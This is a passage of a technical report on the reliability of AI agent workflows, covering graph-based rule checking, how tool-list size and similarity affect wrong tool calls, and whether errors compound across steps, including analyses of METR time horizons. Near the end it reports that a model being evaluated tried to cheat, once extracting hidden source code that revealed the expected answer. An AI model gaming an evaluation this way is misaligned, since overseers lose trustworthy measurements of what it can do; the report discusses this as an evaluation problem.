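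To check whether a refund can happen without approval, the program deletes all the approval steps and searches again. If it can still reach the refund, some path avoids approval, and the program prints that path. A developer could test an ordering rule the same way, by deleting `read_policy` and seeing whether `issue_refund` is still reachable. In the graph with two successors per tool, the search would find the path from `find_customer` through `find_order` to the refund. For an agent with no constraints, the search would always find a path, since any tool can be the first call.

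Other rules require memory, such as Xavier and colleagues' example that an agent must anonymize personal data within three steps of fetching it. The program converts this rule into an automaton, a simple machine whose five states record whether data is waiting to be anonymized, how long it has waited, and whether the agent has broken the rule. It then searches over pairs of a node and a state. A graph with 12 nodes has at most 12 × 5 = 60 such pairs, so for any given rule the work still grows linearly with the graph. Combining rules takes more computation because their states multiply. Ten rules with three states each would produce 3^10 = 59,049 states as a single automaton, but only 30 if the program checks them one by one.

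In tests on artificial graphs, the structural checks took 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000. Xavier and colleagues attribute this 26-fold increase to inefficient scanning in two of the checks. They also wrote 18 realistic workflows of 5 to 12 nodes and deliberately included typical faults. The program found structural faults in five of them, such as an email workflow in which the drafting step led nowhere. Because the faults were included deliberately, this result doesn't show how common they are in practice.

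A workflow that passes may still be unsafe if the rule is badly written. One example policy, meant to ensure that new software releases are approved, requires approval to follow each release. As Xavier and colleagues define this type of rule, the automaton reports a violation only if the agent makes a second release without approval in between. An agent that makes a single release and never gets approval would pass.

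Xavier and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The search treats every branch as possible, so it may warn about paths that no real run would take. If the software changes the graph during a run, the earlier result no longer applies. In one of the four frameworks, the program identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it can miss a step whose name lacks that word.

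Many faults also can't be seen in the shape of the graph. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 783 reports of faulty workflow logic from 13 frameworks. About a quarter of the faults were visible in the nodes and edges alone, such as a loop with no exit. A runaway loop between agents once cost a company $47,000 in a single run that should have cost less than $50. The other three-quarters depended on how the steps behave. For example, two steps running in parallel may write to the same field, so that one result silently replaces the other. The paper's analyzer adds labels for such behavior to the graph. On a test set of 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84 percent of the faults, and 91 percent of its warnings were correct.

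Even a formal proof about a workflow leaves out the model's own errors. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that earlier steps supply everything a later step needs. The proof assumes that a model with the right inputs can produce the step's intended output, so it sets aside this report's ε. Such a proof could establish that `find_order` always receives a customer record, but it would still hold if the record belonged to the other Ana.

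### When rules make the search harder

Rules reduce the number of acceptable workflows, but they can increase the work of finding one. In *Constraint-Guided Workflow Composition Based on the EDAM Ontology*, Lamprecht, Naujokat and colleagues (2010) gave a program the descriptions of 22 services for analyzing biological data. The program used no language model and searched systematically for chains of up to five services that start with a DNA sequence and end with something a viewer can display.

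The program first found 264,118 chains. Ignoring differences in order left 5,325, and letting each service use only the output of the one before it left 2,269. Lamprecht and colleagues then added rules to this last version:

| Rules | Nodes searched | Chains found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34,026 | 2,269 |
| Ban four services that only load, save or display data | 1,139 | 55 |
| Never use the service Gblocks twice | 82,343 | 2,194 |
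| Both of these rules | 1,103 | 49 |
| The Gblocks rule and three requirements on what the chain must include | 1,764,843 | 0 |

Banning the four services shrinks the search because the program can discard a chain as soon as one of them appears in it. The rule about Gblocks, applied by itself, eliminates only 75 chains and more than doubles the search. The program has to track whether each chain has already used Gblocks, so two partial chains that have produced the same kind of data are no longer interchangeable if only one of them has used it.

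The program also has to keep track of which of the three requirements are still open. One requires the chain to search a database for similar sequences and later align them, and another requires it to build an evolutionary tree. The program can't reject a chain for lacking a tree until there is no room left to add one. Lamprecht and colleagues explain that the search space may grow with the product of the sizes of the rules, the same multiplication that occurs when *Agentproof* combines automata. With all four rules, the program searched 52 times as many nodes as it did with none and found nothing because, according to Lamprecht and colleagues, the rules required a chain of more than five services.

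These figures concern software that designs workflows, such as *FLOWSCOUT*. They don't measure the error rate of an agent that picks one call at a time. For both kinds of system, whether a rule helps depends on the task. Lamprecht and colleagues note that their most effective rule, the ban on the four services, would exclude correct chains if an analysis needed to load a second file.

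## Does a larger choice of tools cause more wrong calls?

A larger branching factor b raises the risk of error only if it also raises the step error rate ε, and whether it does is an open question. If an agent picks `issue_refund` more reliably from a list of eight tools than from a list of 600, developers have a reason to shorten the list even when every tool on it is harmless.

### How rivals add up

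Suppose the language model scores each tool on how well it fits the next step, then picks each one with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Language models turn scores into probabilities for tokens in the same way. If the right tool outscores every other tool by the same gap g, each rival is e^(−g) times as likely as the right tool. There are b − 1 rivals, so

ε = (b − 1)e^(−g) / (1 + (b − 1)e^(−g))

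At a gap of 8, each wrong tool is about 3,000 times less likely than the right one. These small chances add up, so ε is 0.5 percent with 15 tools and 18 percent with 640. With 640 tools, a gap of 12 would reduce ε to 0.4 percent.

Real rivals aren't equally close. If rival i trails by gᵢ, the general formula is

R = Σ e^(−gᵢ), ε = R / (1 + R)

where R is the ratio of wrong choices to right ones. A rival's contribution to R shrinks exponentially with its gap, so one close rival can outweigh hundreds of distant ones. Suppose the shop adds 600 tools for booking meeting rooms and similar jobs, all 15 points behind `issue_refund`. Together they raise ε by about 0.02 percentage points. A single new tool called `issue_store_credit`, only 2 points behind, raises it by about 12.

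The formula keeps the gaps fixed as the list grows. But 600 extra descriptions also lengthen the prompt, which may make the scores less accurate and so narrow the gaps. An experiment that only adds tools can't separate the effect of more choices from the effect of a longer prompt.

### Accuracy on longer lists

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, describe a gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs between agents and their tools. For comparison, they gave the model Qwen3.6-plus a full list of tools at once, drawn from the public collection ToolBench. The model selected the right tool 92.4 percent of the time when the list had 15 tools and 78.2 percent when it had 640.

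Suppose every call in a ten-call run had these error rates and errors were independent. Then 45 percent of runs (0.924^10) would contain no wrong selection with 15 tools, but only 9 percent would with 640 tools. These figures are calculated rather than observed, because the test measured one selection at a time.

If every added tool had been as distracting as the first 14 incorrect ones, accuracy with 640 tools would have fallen much further, to about 21 percent. The number of incorrect tools rose 46-fold, from 14 to 639, but the ratio of wrong to right choices rose only 3.4-fold. The average added tool was therefore roughly a twentieth as distracting as one of the original 14. The true gap between added and original tools may be smaller, since some of the errors with 15 tools may have had nothing to do with the incorrect tools available.

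More tools can also help. *TimeART* (2026) describes a model trained to use tools for analyzing data that changes over time. When the list grew from 5 tools to 21, this model's accuracy rose from 48.5 to 57.1 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, which lacked this training, fell from 43.5 to 40.3 percent. The formula leaves out the benefit of more tools because it assumes that the right tool is always on the list. A list of only five tools may not include the best one for a question.

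### Similar tools and vague requests

The clearest evidence that similarity matters comes from an experiment on skills, which are named sets of instructions that a model picks by their descriptions, much as it picks tools. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini up to 20 clearly distinct skills, and both chose correctly every time. Li then added look-alikes, such as a skill for averages beside one for sums. Replacing half of a library of 20 distinct skills with look-alikes of the other half lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 percent. With ten skills and two look-alikes of each, GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37 percent.

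In another of Li's tests, accuracy was above 90 percent with up to 20 skills but about 20 percent with 200. The fitted curve resembles the formula for equal rivals, but with the number of skills raised to a power of about 1.6 or 1.7 instead of 1. The odds of an error thus grew faster than the number of skills, whereas on ToolBench they grew much more slowly than the number of tools.

Accuracy probably collapsed because many of the skills Li added were near-duplicates. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five versions in each, so a larger library had more near-duplicates as well as more skills. A model that always found the right category but guessed among the five versions would also score 20 percent. Li tested old models on synthetic skills, so the library size at which accuracy collapsed may not apply to newer models.

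Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the catalog of a real office assistant. The catalog includes many overlapping tools, such as Gmail and Outlook for email, and they varied its size from 51 to 584 tools. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen tools that are valid) with recall (the share of valid tools that the model chose). When a request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", F1 stayed above 90 percent at every size. When a request only described the need, F1 fell by 16 to 23 points as the catalog grew. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 58.2 to 42.1.

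A long list of tools therefore did little harm when the request identified the right one. In the formula, naming Gmail widens the gap between Gmail and every other tool. Ana's request for her money back is less explicit, and if the shop offers both refunds and store credit, the agent has to work out which she means.

The drop in F1 overstates the rise in ε. As the catalog grew, the average number of valid tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. A model that picked one of two valid tools lost recall without making a wrong call. GPT-5.4's precision, which is closer to what ε measures, fell only from 68 to 60 percent.

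Few of its errors came from confusing near-duplicates. With all 584 tools available, 19 percent of its choices wrongly went to general-purpose agents such as web search, another 14 percent to tools of the wrong kind, and only about 3 percent to a similar tool of the right kind. The last figure is low partly because the scoring accepted many similar tools as valid. But the result also shows that a vaguely described tool can seem a plausible choice for almost every request, even when no other tool resembles it.

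### More options or a longer prompt?

In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) added randomly chosen, irrelevant tools until the list filled 120,000 tokens, growing from an average of 49 tools to 741. They reported that accuracy fell by 7 to 85 percent, excluding Mistral-large, which fell from 94 percent to zero on the simplest set of questions. On the same set, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 76 to 94 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 22 to 93 percent.

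If irrelevant tools are unlikely to be mistaken for the correct one, their number alone should have done almost no harm. Many of the errors were badly formatted calls or, in Mistral-large's case, invented function names, rather than choices of a wrong tool from the list. In Alibaba's tests, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent as the list grew. These failures suggest that the models had trouble with the long prompt itself.

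Kate and colleagues also moved the right tool to different positions in the longest list, without changing which tools were in it. Depending on the position, BitAgent-8B's accuracy on the simplest questions ranged from 12 to 57 percent, and GPT-4o's from 74 to 83 percent. In a third test, they lengthened the conversation instead of the tool list. When ToolACE-8B needed a fact from an earlier tool result, its accuracy fell from 91 percent at 10,000 tokens to 29 percent at 80,000. But when the user had stated the fact, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy stayed above 95 percent at every length.

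Li, by contrast, lengthened each skill's instructions from about 30 tokens to about 300, kept the number of skills the same, and found that accuracy hardly changed. With 150 skills, the longer instructions add about 40,000 tokens to the prompt. Li notes that the added text may not have been complex enough to interfere with the choice of skill. A model can easily ignore generic instructions about formatting and error handling, but it has to find a fact buried in a long conversation.

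Length and similar tools both appear to cause errors, but the size of each effect depends on the model and the kind of text. If length is the problem, the shop could shorten its tool descriptions and keep every tool. It has to remove similar tools or make them easier to tell apart if they are the problem.

### Showing the model a short list

The most common remedy is retrieval, in which a search program selects a few promising tools for each request and the model chooses among them. This shortens the prompt and removes most of the wrong options. On ToolBench with 480 tools, Alibaba's gateway selected 15 for the model, which then picked the right one on 94.4 percent of requests. Gillespie and Perry's version, which selected 20 by similarity of meaning, raised F1 on the full catalog by 10 to 11 points for all three models. On 1,435 real requests labeled by people, the gain was 10 to 17 points.

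But the model can't choose the right tool if the list omits it, as it did for about 9 percent of Gillespie and Perry's requests. Even so, the share of requests for which GPT-5.4 chose at least one valid tool rose from 69 to 80 percent.

The length of the list involves a compromise. Li and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on 3,616 Alibaba tools:

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it is on the list | Right choice overall |
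|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Going from 5 tools to 15 lowers the model's accuracy in choosing by 4.7 points, while going from 15 to 50 lowers it by only 1.9 more. This pattern would occur if some wrong tools were easier to mistake for the right one than others, since the search program lists the closest matches first. Some of the first drop is probably because requests whose right tool ranks only tenth tend to be harder anyway.

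A fixed-length tool list is longer than needed for easy requests and too short for hard ones. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide for each request when to stop adding tools. On ToolBench, its lists averaged 4.4 tools and included the right one 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 percent for a fixed list of five. But it found 16.7 percent of the right tools that the search had ranked 6th to 20th, all of which a list of five misses. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1 percent of the time from the program's lists and 87.1 percent from the fixed ones.

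The search program can also confuse similar tools. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, because near-duplicates pushed the right tool off the list. The best search method also depends on the catalog. Alibaba's tool names include distinctive product terms, so matching words as well as meaning raised the share of lists that contained the right tool from 83.1 to 98.2 percent. In the office catalog, where many tools share the same vocabulary, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.8 when the search matched words alone, which was worse than when it was shown all 584 tools.

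Workflows also make the right tools harder to find, because a request usually describes its goal and not the steps to reach it. Ana's message resembles the description of `issue_refund` but not that of `read_policy`. On Alibaba's 3,616 tools, a single search returned every prerequisite for only 24.5 percent of requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1 percent, but the model never found the whole set when a task involved five or more related tools. The gateway now works out in advance which tools need another tool's output and adds any missing prerequisites. This wouldn't add `read_policy`, because `issue_refund` doesn't use its output.

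Even a good tool search is more likely to miss at least once in a longer run. If each of ten calls needed a new list and each list had a 98.2 percent chance of containing the right tool, independently of the others, 17 percent of runs would reach a step where the right tool was missing. With Gillespie and Perry's miss rate of 9 percent, the figure would be 61 percent. An agent that notices the tool is missing can search again, but if it uses the nearest substitute instead, it makes a wrong call.

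### Making tools easier to tell apart

Developers can also keep the tools and rewrite their descriptions. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often chose more powerful tools than the task required. Stating each tool's privilege level and cost reduced the rate of such choices from 38.4 to 19.1 percent for Qwen3.5-397B and from 5.7 to 2.4 percent for GPT-5.2.

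Gillespie and Perry, by contrast, added examples, tags and fuller descriptions and gained less than one point when the model chose among individual tools. The two results measure different errors, but both are consistent with the idea that a description helps when it states how a tool differs from the alternatives. "Returns money to the original card" distinguishes `issue_refund` from `issue_store_credit`, while three examples of polite refund requests would not.

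Li recommends merging skills that overlap too much. Merging removes the choice between similar tools, but it can move the decision into an argument. If the shop combines refunds and store credit into one tool with a `method` setting, the agent can still pick the wrong method. The merge lowers ε only if that setting is easier to get right than the choice of tool was, for example because the harness fills it in from the order.

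Grouping keeps the tools separate but has the model choose a group first and then a tool within it. For libraries of 60 to 120 skills, Li found that this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to between 83 and 85 percent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72 percent. However, these synthetic groups were unusually clear. In the office catalog, the model picked a correct group only 83 percent of the time, and after picking a wrong one it could not reach the right tool. The two-stage method scored 47.9, better than the full list but worse than a short list of individual tools.

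### An experiment that would settle the question

In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to running the test needed to resolve the dispute. They turned steps from solved mathematics problems into tools, then added 5 to 50 unneeded tools at five levels of similarity to the right ones. The problems required from one to eight or more dependent steps.

For GPT-4o-mini, the number of steps affected accuracy far more than the number of tools. With no unneeded tools, accuracy was 88 percent on two-step problems and 60 percent on six-step problems. Increasing the most similar unneeded tools from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy on six-step problems only from 62 to 59 percent, and raised it on four-step problems from 78 to 85 percent. Choi and colleagues conclude that similar tools make long chains harder, but the group with the longest chains probably has only seven problems, since all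 its scores are multiples of one-seventh.

The newer models were given only five unneeded tools, and they often solved the problems without using any. GPT-5 answered 99.2 percent of the problems correctly with and without the extra tools, but it called a tool on only about 4 to 5 percent of them, so its score mostly reflects its mathematical ability.

A decisive experiment would use tasks that no model can complete without tools, such as refund cases that depend on a private database. Each task would stay the same while the researchers varied three things separately:

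- the number of tools, for example 15, 150 and 600;
- how many of the added tools resemble the right ones;
- the length of the prompt, with neutral text in place of the missing tool descriptions so that a list of 15 tools could be as long as a list of 600.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) applies the same principle on a small scale by testing a model on a question with and without one unnecessary tool. The larger experiment would also need to shuffle the tool list, since position affects accuracy, and count missing calls and wrong arguments as well as wrong tools. It would need to run current models through whole workflows, because results from earlier calls lengthen the prompt and may change how much a long tool list affects accuracy.

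If b matters in itself, errors should increase when unrelated tools replace neutral text of the same length. If errors increase only when look-alike tools replace the text, the cause is similarity. If neutral text causes as many errors as unrelated tools, the cause is length. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent per call from one of 2 percent takes about 2,300 calls in each condition, or nearly 400 six-call runs, and more if errors cluster within runs.

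## Do errors occur independently from step to step?

Errors would cluster in the refund agent's runs if picking the wrong Ana made its later calls worse, or if some customers' cases were harder than others. The product rule assumes neither is true. Without that assumption, the chance of an error-free run is the product of 1 − hₜ over all the steps, where hₜ is the hazard at step t, meaning the chance of an error at that step given that there were none before it.

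The hazard hₜ is the error rate at step t among runs that are still error-free, while the step error rate εₜ covers all runs. Suppose that a tenth of runs contain a wrong call before step 6, and that at step 6 the agent errs in 1 percent of the error-free runs and 41 percent of the others. Then ε₆ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41, or 5 percent, but h₆ is only 1 percent. Of the two, only h₆ affects the chance of an error-free run.

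If an agent is more likely to make a mistake after it has already made one, the hazard (the chance of an error at a step, given none so far) is lower than the step error rate. The product rule then underestimates the share of error-free runs.

### Easy and hard tasks

Errors can cluster even when no error causes another. Suppose the agent never errs on the easy half of the shop's cases, but has an independent 10 percent chance of error on each call in the hard half. Its average step error rate is 5 percent, so the product rule predicts that 36 percent of 20-call runs will be error-free. The true figure is 56 percent, because all of the easy runs and 12 percent of the hard ones are error-free. At 100 calls, the product rule predicts 0.6 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent.

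The hazard falls during these runs, even though the agent's error rate never changes within any case:

| Call | Share of hard cases among runs with no error so far | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.2% |

Hard cases produce errors early and leave the error-free group, so the later hazards come mostly from easy cases. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to make an error as it works.

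Differences between cases make error-free runs more common than the average error rate suggests, whereas differences between steps make them rarer.

### Chains of 20 subtasks

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the product rule with the results of 19 models. They work at Postman, which makes software for developers who use APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data and actions from one another. Each task starts with a failed request and an error message that contains a hint. In one task, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number.

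The agent has seven tools: `read`, `write`, `edit`, `search`, `execute`, `clarify` and `report_blocked`. The tasks take place in 13 simulated systems, which Wan and colleagues call worlds. They consist of 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks. In a chain, a later subtask may need an identifier that an earlier one created. Each model attempted every task five times. To pass, it had to leave evidence of the required calls in the simulated system and give a final answer that was correct in every field.

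The models passed 92.9 percent of attempts at single subtasks and 74.4 percent of attempts at 20-subtask chains in nine worlds. To predict the chain success rate if errors were independent, Wan and colleagues multiplied the 20 subtask success rates for each model in each world. The predictions averaged 41.4 percent. Strong models and easy worlds can't explain the gap, because each prediction covered a single model in a single world. The observed rate corresponds to a 1.5 percent failure rate per subtask, and the predicted rate to 4.3 percent. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction was almost exact, at 84.4 percent compared with an observed 84.3 percent.

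Some of the gap comes from the grading. The software checks a chain's final answer, its final state and only the earlier results that the chain depends on, so an agent can pass without completing every subtask. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains had a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. If only about seven of the 20 subtasks had to go right, independent errors at the predicted rate would also produce a success rate of about 74 percent. Wan and colleagues name selective grading as one likely cause of the gap. The other is correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the rest. They don't estimate how much each contributes.

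The failures were also mostly of one kind. Of the 855 attempts at the 20-subtask chains in the nine worlds, 219 failed. In 169 of these, or 77 percent, the agent brought the system to the correct state but then gave a faulty answer, such as one with a wrong value or a missing field. The refund agent would fail in the same way if it paid Ana her $38 and then told her the wrong amount.

Two worlds account for 167 of those 169 failures. The models passed 4 percent of attempts in one and 18 percent in the other, compared with about 92 percent in the remaining seven worlds, which is almost the same as on single subtasks. Most of the decline from 92.9 to 74.4 percent therefore comes from failures on the final answer in these two worlds, not from errors that build up steadily over 20 subtasks. The overall success rate also depends heavily on the choice of worlds, and would be about 83 or 84 percent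 if a typical world replaced either of these two.

The nine worlds exclude two others in which no model passed the 20-subtask chain. In those two, the grader checks steps that the instructions don't mention, although a correct solution exists. Including them lowers the success rate to 60.9 percent, which is still higher than the product rule predicts. Even if the rule gave a 100 percent chance of success in both, its average prediction for all eleven worlds would be only 52 percent.

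The results of the five attempts at each task are further evidence that some tasks were harder than others. If a model had an 88 percent chance of passing each attempt, whatever the task, it would pass all five attempts on 53 percent of tasks. The strongest models had average pass rates between 85 and 89 percent, and the share of tasks they passed all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower, because they passed most tasks every time and failed a few almost every time.

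### A claim that success falls faster than the product rule

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need:

| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
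| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

According to Khanal and colleagues, a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors are positively correlated and success falls faster than the product rule predicts. In a mathematical argument in their appendix, they correctly show that positive correlation raises the variance of the number of errors per run. But their conclusion that error-free runs become rarer is backwards. If the step error rates stay the same, so does the average number of errors. More variance then usually means that the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs without any.

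Two steps with an error rate of 10 percent each are enough to test the argument. If we subtract both error rates from 1, we subtract the runs with two errors twice, so we have to add them back once:

P(both right) = 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + P(both wrong)

If the errors are independent, P(both wrong) is 0.01 and the probability of an error-free run is 0.81. Positive correlation raises both probabilities by the covariance of the two errors. If the two errors always occur together, the covariance is 0.09 and 90 percent of runs are error-free. The formula in the appendix gives an upper limit of 75 percent for the same case.

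The data don't clearly show a faster decline either. Khanal and colleagues use a model's success rate on short tasks, p, to predict a rate of p² for the second group and p⁴ for the third. They highlight Qwen3 30B, which was predicted to succeed 33.0 percent of the time in the third group but succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time. But if we apply the rule to all ten models, eight did better than predicted in that group. In the second group, six did worse than predicted, one by only 0.2 percentage points.

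The exponents are also rough guesses. A task in the third group takes a person at least six times as long as one in the first, and with an exponent of six, all ten models did better than predicted. Counting tool calls would measure length more directly, but the count depends on the kind of work. A typical successful run takes 4 to 6 calls in a short software example and 15 to 25 in a long one, whereas some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8. This may be why the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents.

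Khanal and colleagues also report that as tasks got longer, more runs ended before the agent had completed the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1 percent on the shortest tasks to 25 percent on the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors. But a failure at the first subtask can't be caused by a mistake in an earlier one, so a likelier explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the start.

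Steeper declines occur, as in the experiments with robot arms and disaster-response plans, but positively correlated errors can't explain them if each step's error rate is fixed. The hazard must be higher in longer tasks, either because the later steps are harder or because every step is.

### The half-life of an agent

Much of the debate about hazards concerns data from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people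 took.

The hazard in this debate is the chance that the agent fails the task per minute of human work, not the chance that it makes a wrong tool call. Human minutes don't correspond to a fixed number of calls, since a task that takes a person an hour might take the agent five calls or a hundred.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this hazard is constant. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. With T as the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

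S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Given the 50 percent time horizon, the formula determines every other horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. The 99 percent horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50 percent horizon.

Measured horizons are further apart than a constant hazard predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes and the 50 percent horizon 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's later figures as 20 minutes and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (a ratio of 0.22), and 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (0.18). Relative to the constant-hazard prediction, these models failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

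People differed even more from the formula. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would leave only 0.4 percent at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when his own model requires squaring it.)

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

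S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s determines the length of tasks an agent can complete, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

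Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a typical estimated k, because its excellent 50 percent horizon and only average 80 percent horizon should imply an unusually low one. He suspects noise, since there is little data for any single model. The choice of curve is also uncertain. The Weibull curve fits about as well as the one METR uses, but gives 99 percent horizons a twentieth as long, so neither provides a dependable estimate for a company that needs 99 percent reliability.

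### Why a curve across tasks can't show the hazard within one

The five-minute and five-hour tasks in METR's set are separate tasks, not stages of the same one. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones drop out of the successes first and the hazard appears to fall, as it did in the shop's mix of easy and hard cases. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the footnote's point for the type of curve that METR fits. If the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, a set of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a set of tasks that each have a rising hazard. The ratios for o3 and GPT-5 are below a quarter, so their curves don't show that the hazard falls within a task, and neither does a Weibull fit with k below 1.

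The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but increased steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

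Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve does not. Two runs of a one-hour task cover the first hour twice, while one run of a similar two-hour task covers a first and a second hour. If both hours are equally risky, the agent is as likely to succeed in both short runs as in the long one. If the second hour is riskier, the two-hour task is harder than the two short runs together, and a single task as hard as those two runs would take less than two hours.

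In Zhao's model, a task with difficulty Z succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Squaring this gives the chance that two runs both succeed:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

Succeeding twice on a task is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This length ratio is 2 if the hazard is constant, more if it falls during the task, and less if it rises. Because the ratio stays the same when Z differs between tasks, the method can distinguish a changing hazard from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

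Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs. Converted into length ratios, the results for six models on METR's newer set of tasks are:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Length ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1 h 40 min | 0.20 | 1.67 (1.43–2.10) |
| GPT-5 | 4 h 1 min | 0.17 | 1.38 (1.20–1.69) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 0.18 | 1.28 (1.16–1.47) |
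| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 0.14 | 1.45 (1.23–1.89) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 0.10 | 1.45 (1.22–1.90) |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 h 9 min | 0.13 | 1.36 (1.15–1.98) |

These horizons come from Zhao's own fits and differ somewhat from METR's. Every 80 percent horizon is well below 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon, the fraction a constant hazard would give, which would mean a falling hazard on Ord's later reading. Yet the length ratios are all below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. No model's interval lies entirely above 2 in any of Zhao's main analyses, on either version of METR's tasks, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls within a task.

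The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Runs launched at the same time may share a fault, such as a server problem, which makes them agree more often and lowers the ratio. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals were entirely below 2 for all five leading models on the older set of tasks, but for only three of five on the newer set. None of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2 when Zhao used only the newer tasks that METR had timed with people. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and although the central equation is short enough to check by hand, the data analysis is too long to check that way.

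Even a ratio reliably below 2 would have two possible explanations. The hazard may rise during a task, for instance because mistakes build up. Or human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent, and the agent may solve any given task either nearly every time or almost never. METR's data fit the second explanation well. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60 percent expected under independence. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths, but METR's data contain no such tasks.

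Horizons have become harder to interpret with newer models. In a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that its estimate depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A success like this doesn't show how likely the model is to fail when it works honestly. METR also described measurement as getting harder in the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

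### What repeated runs of the same task would have to show

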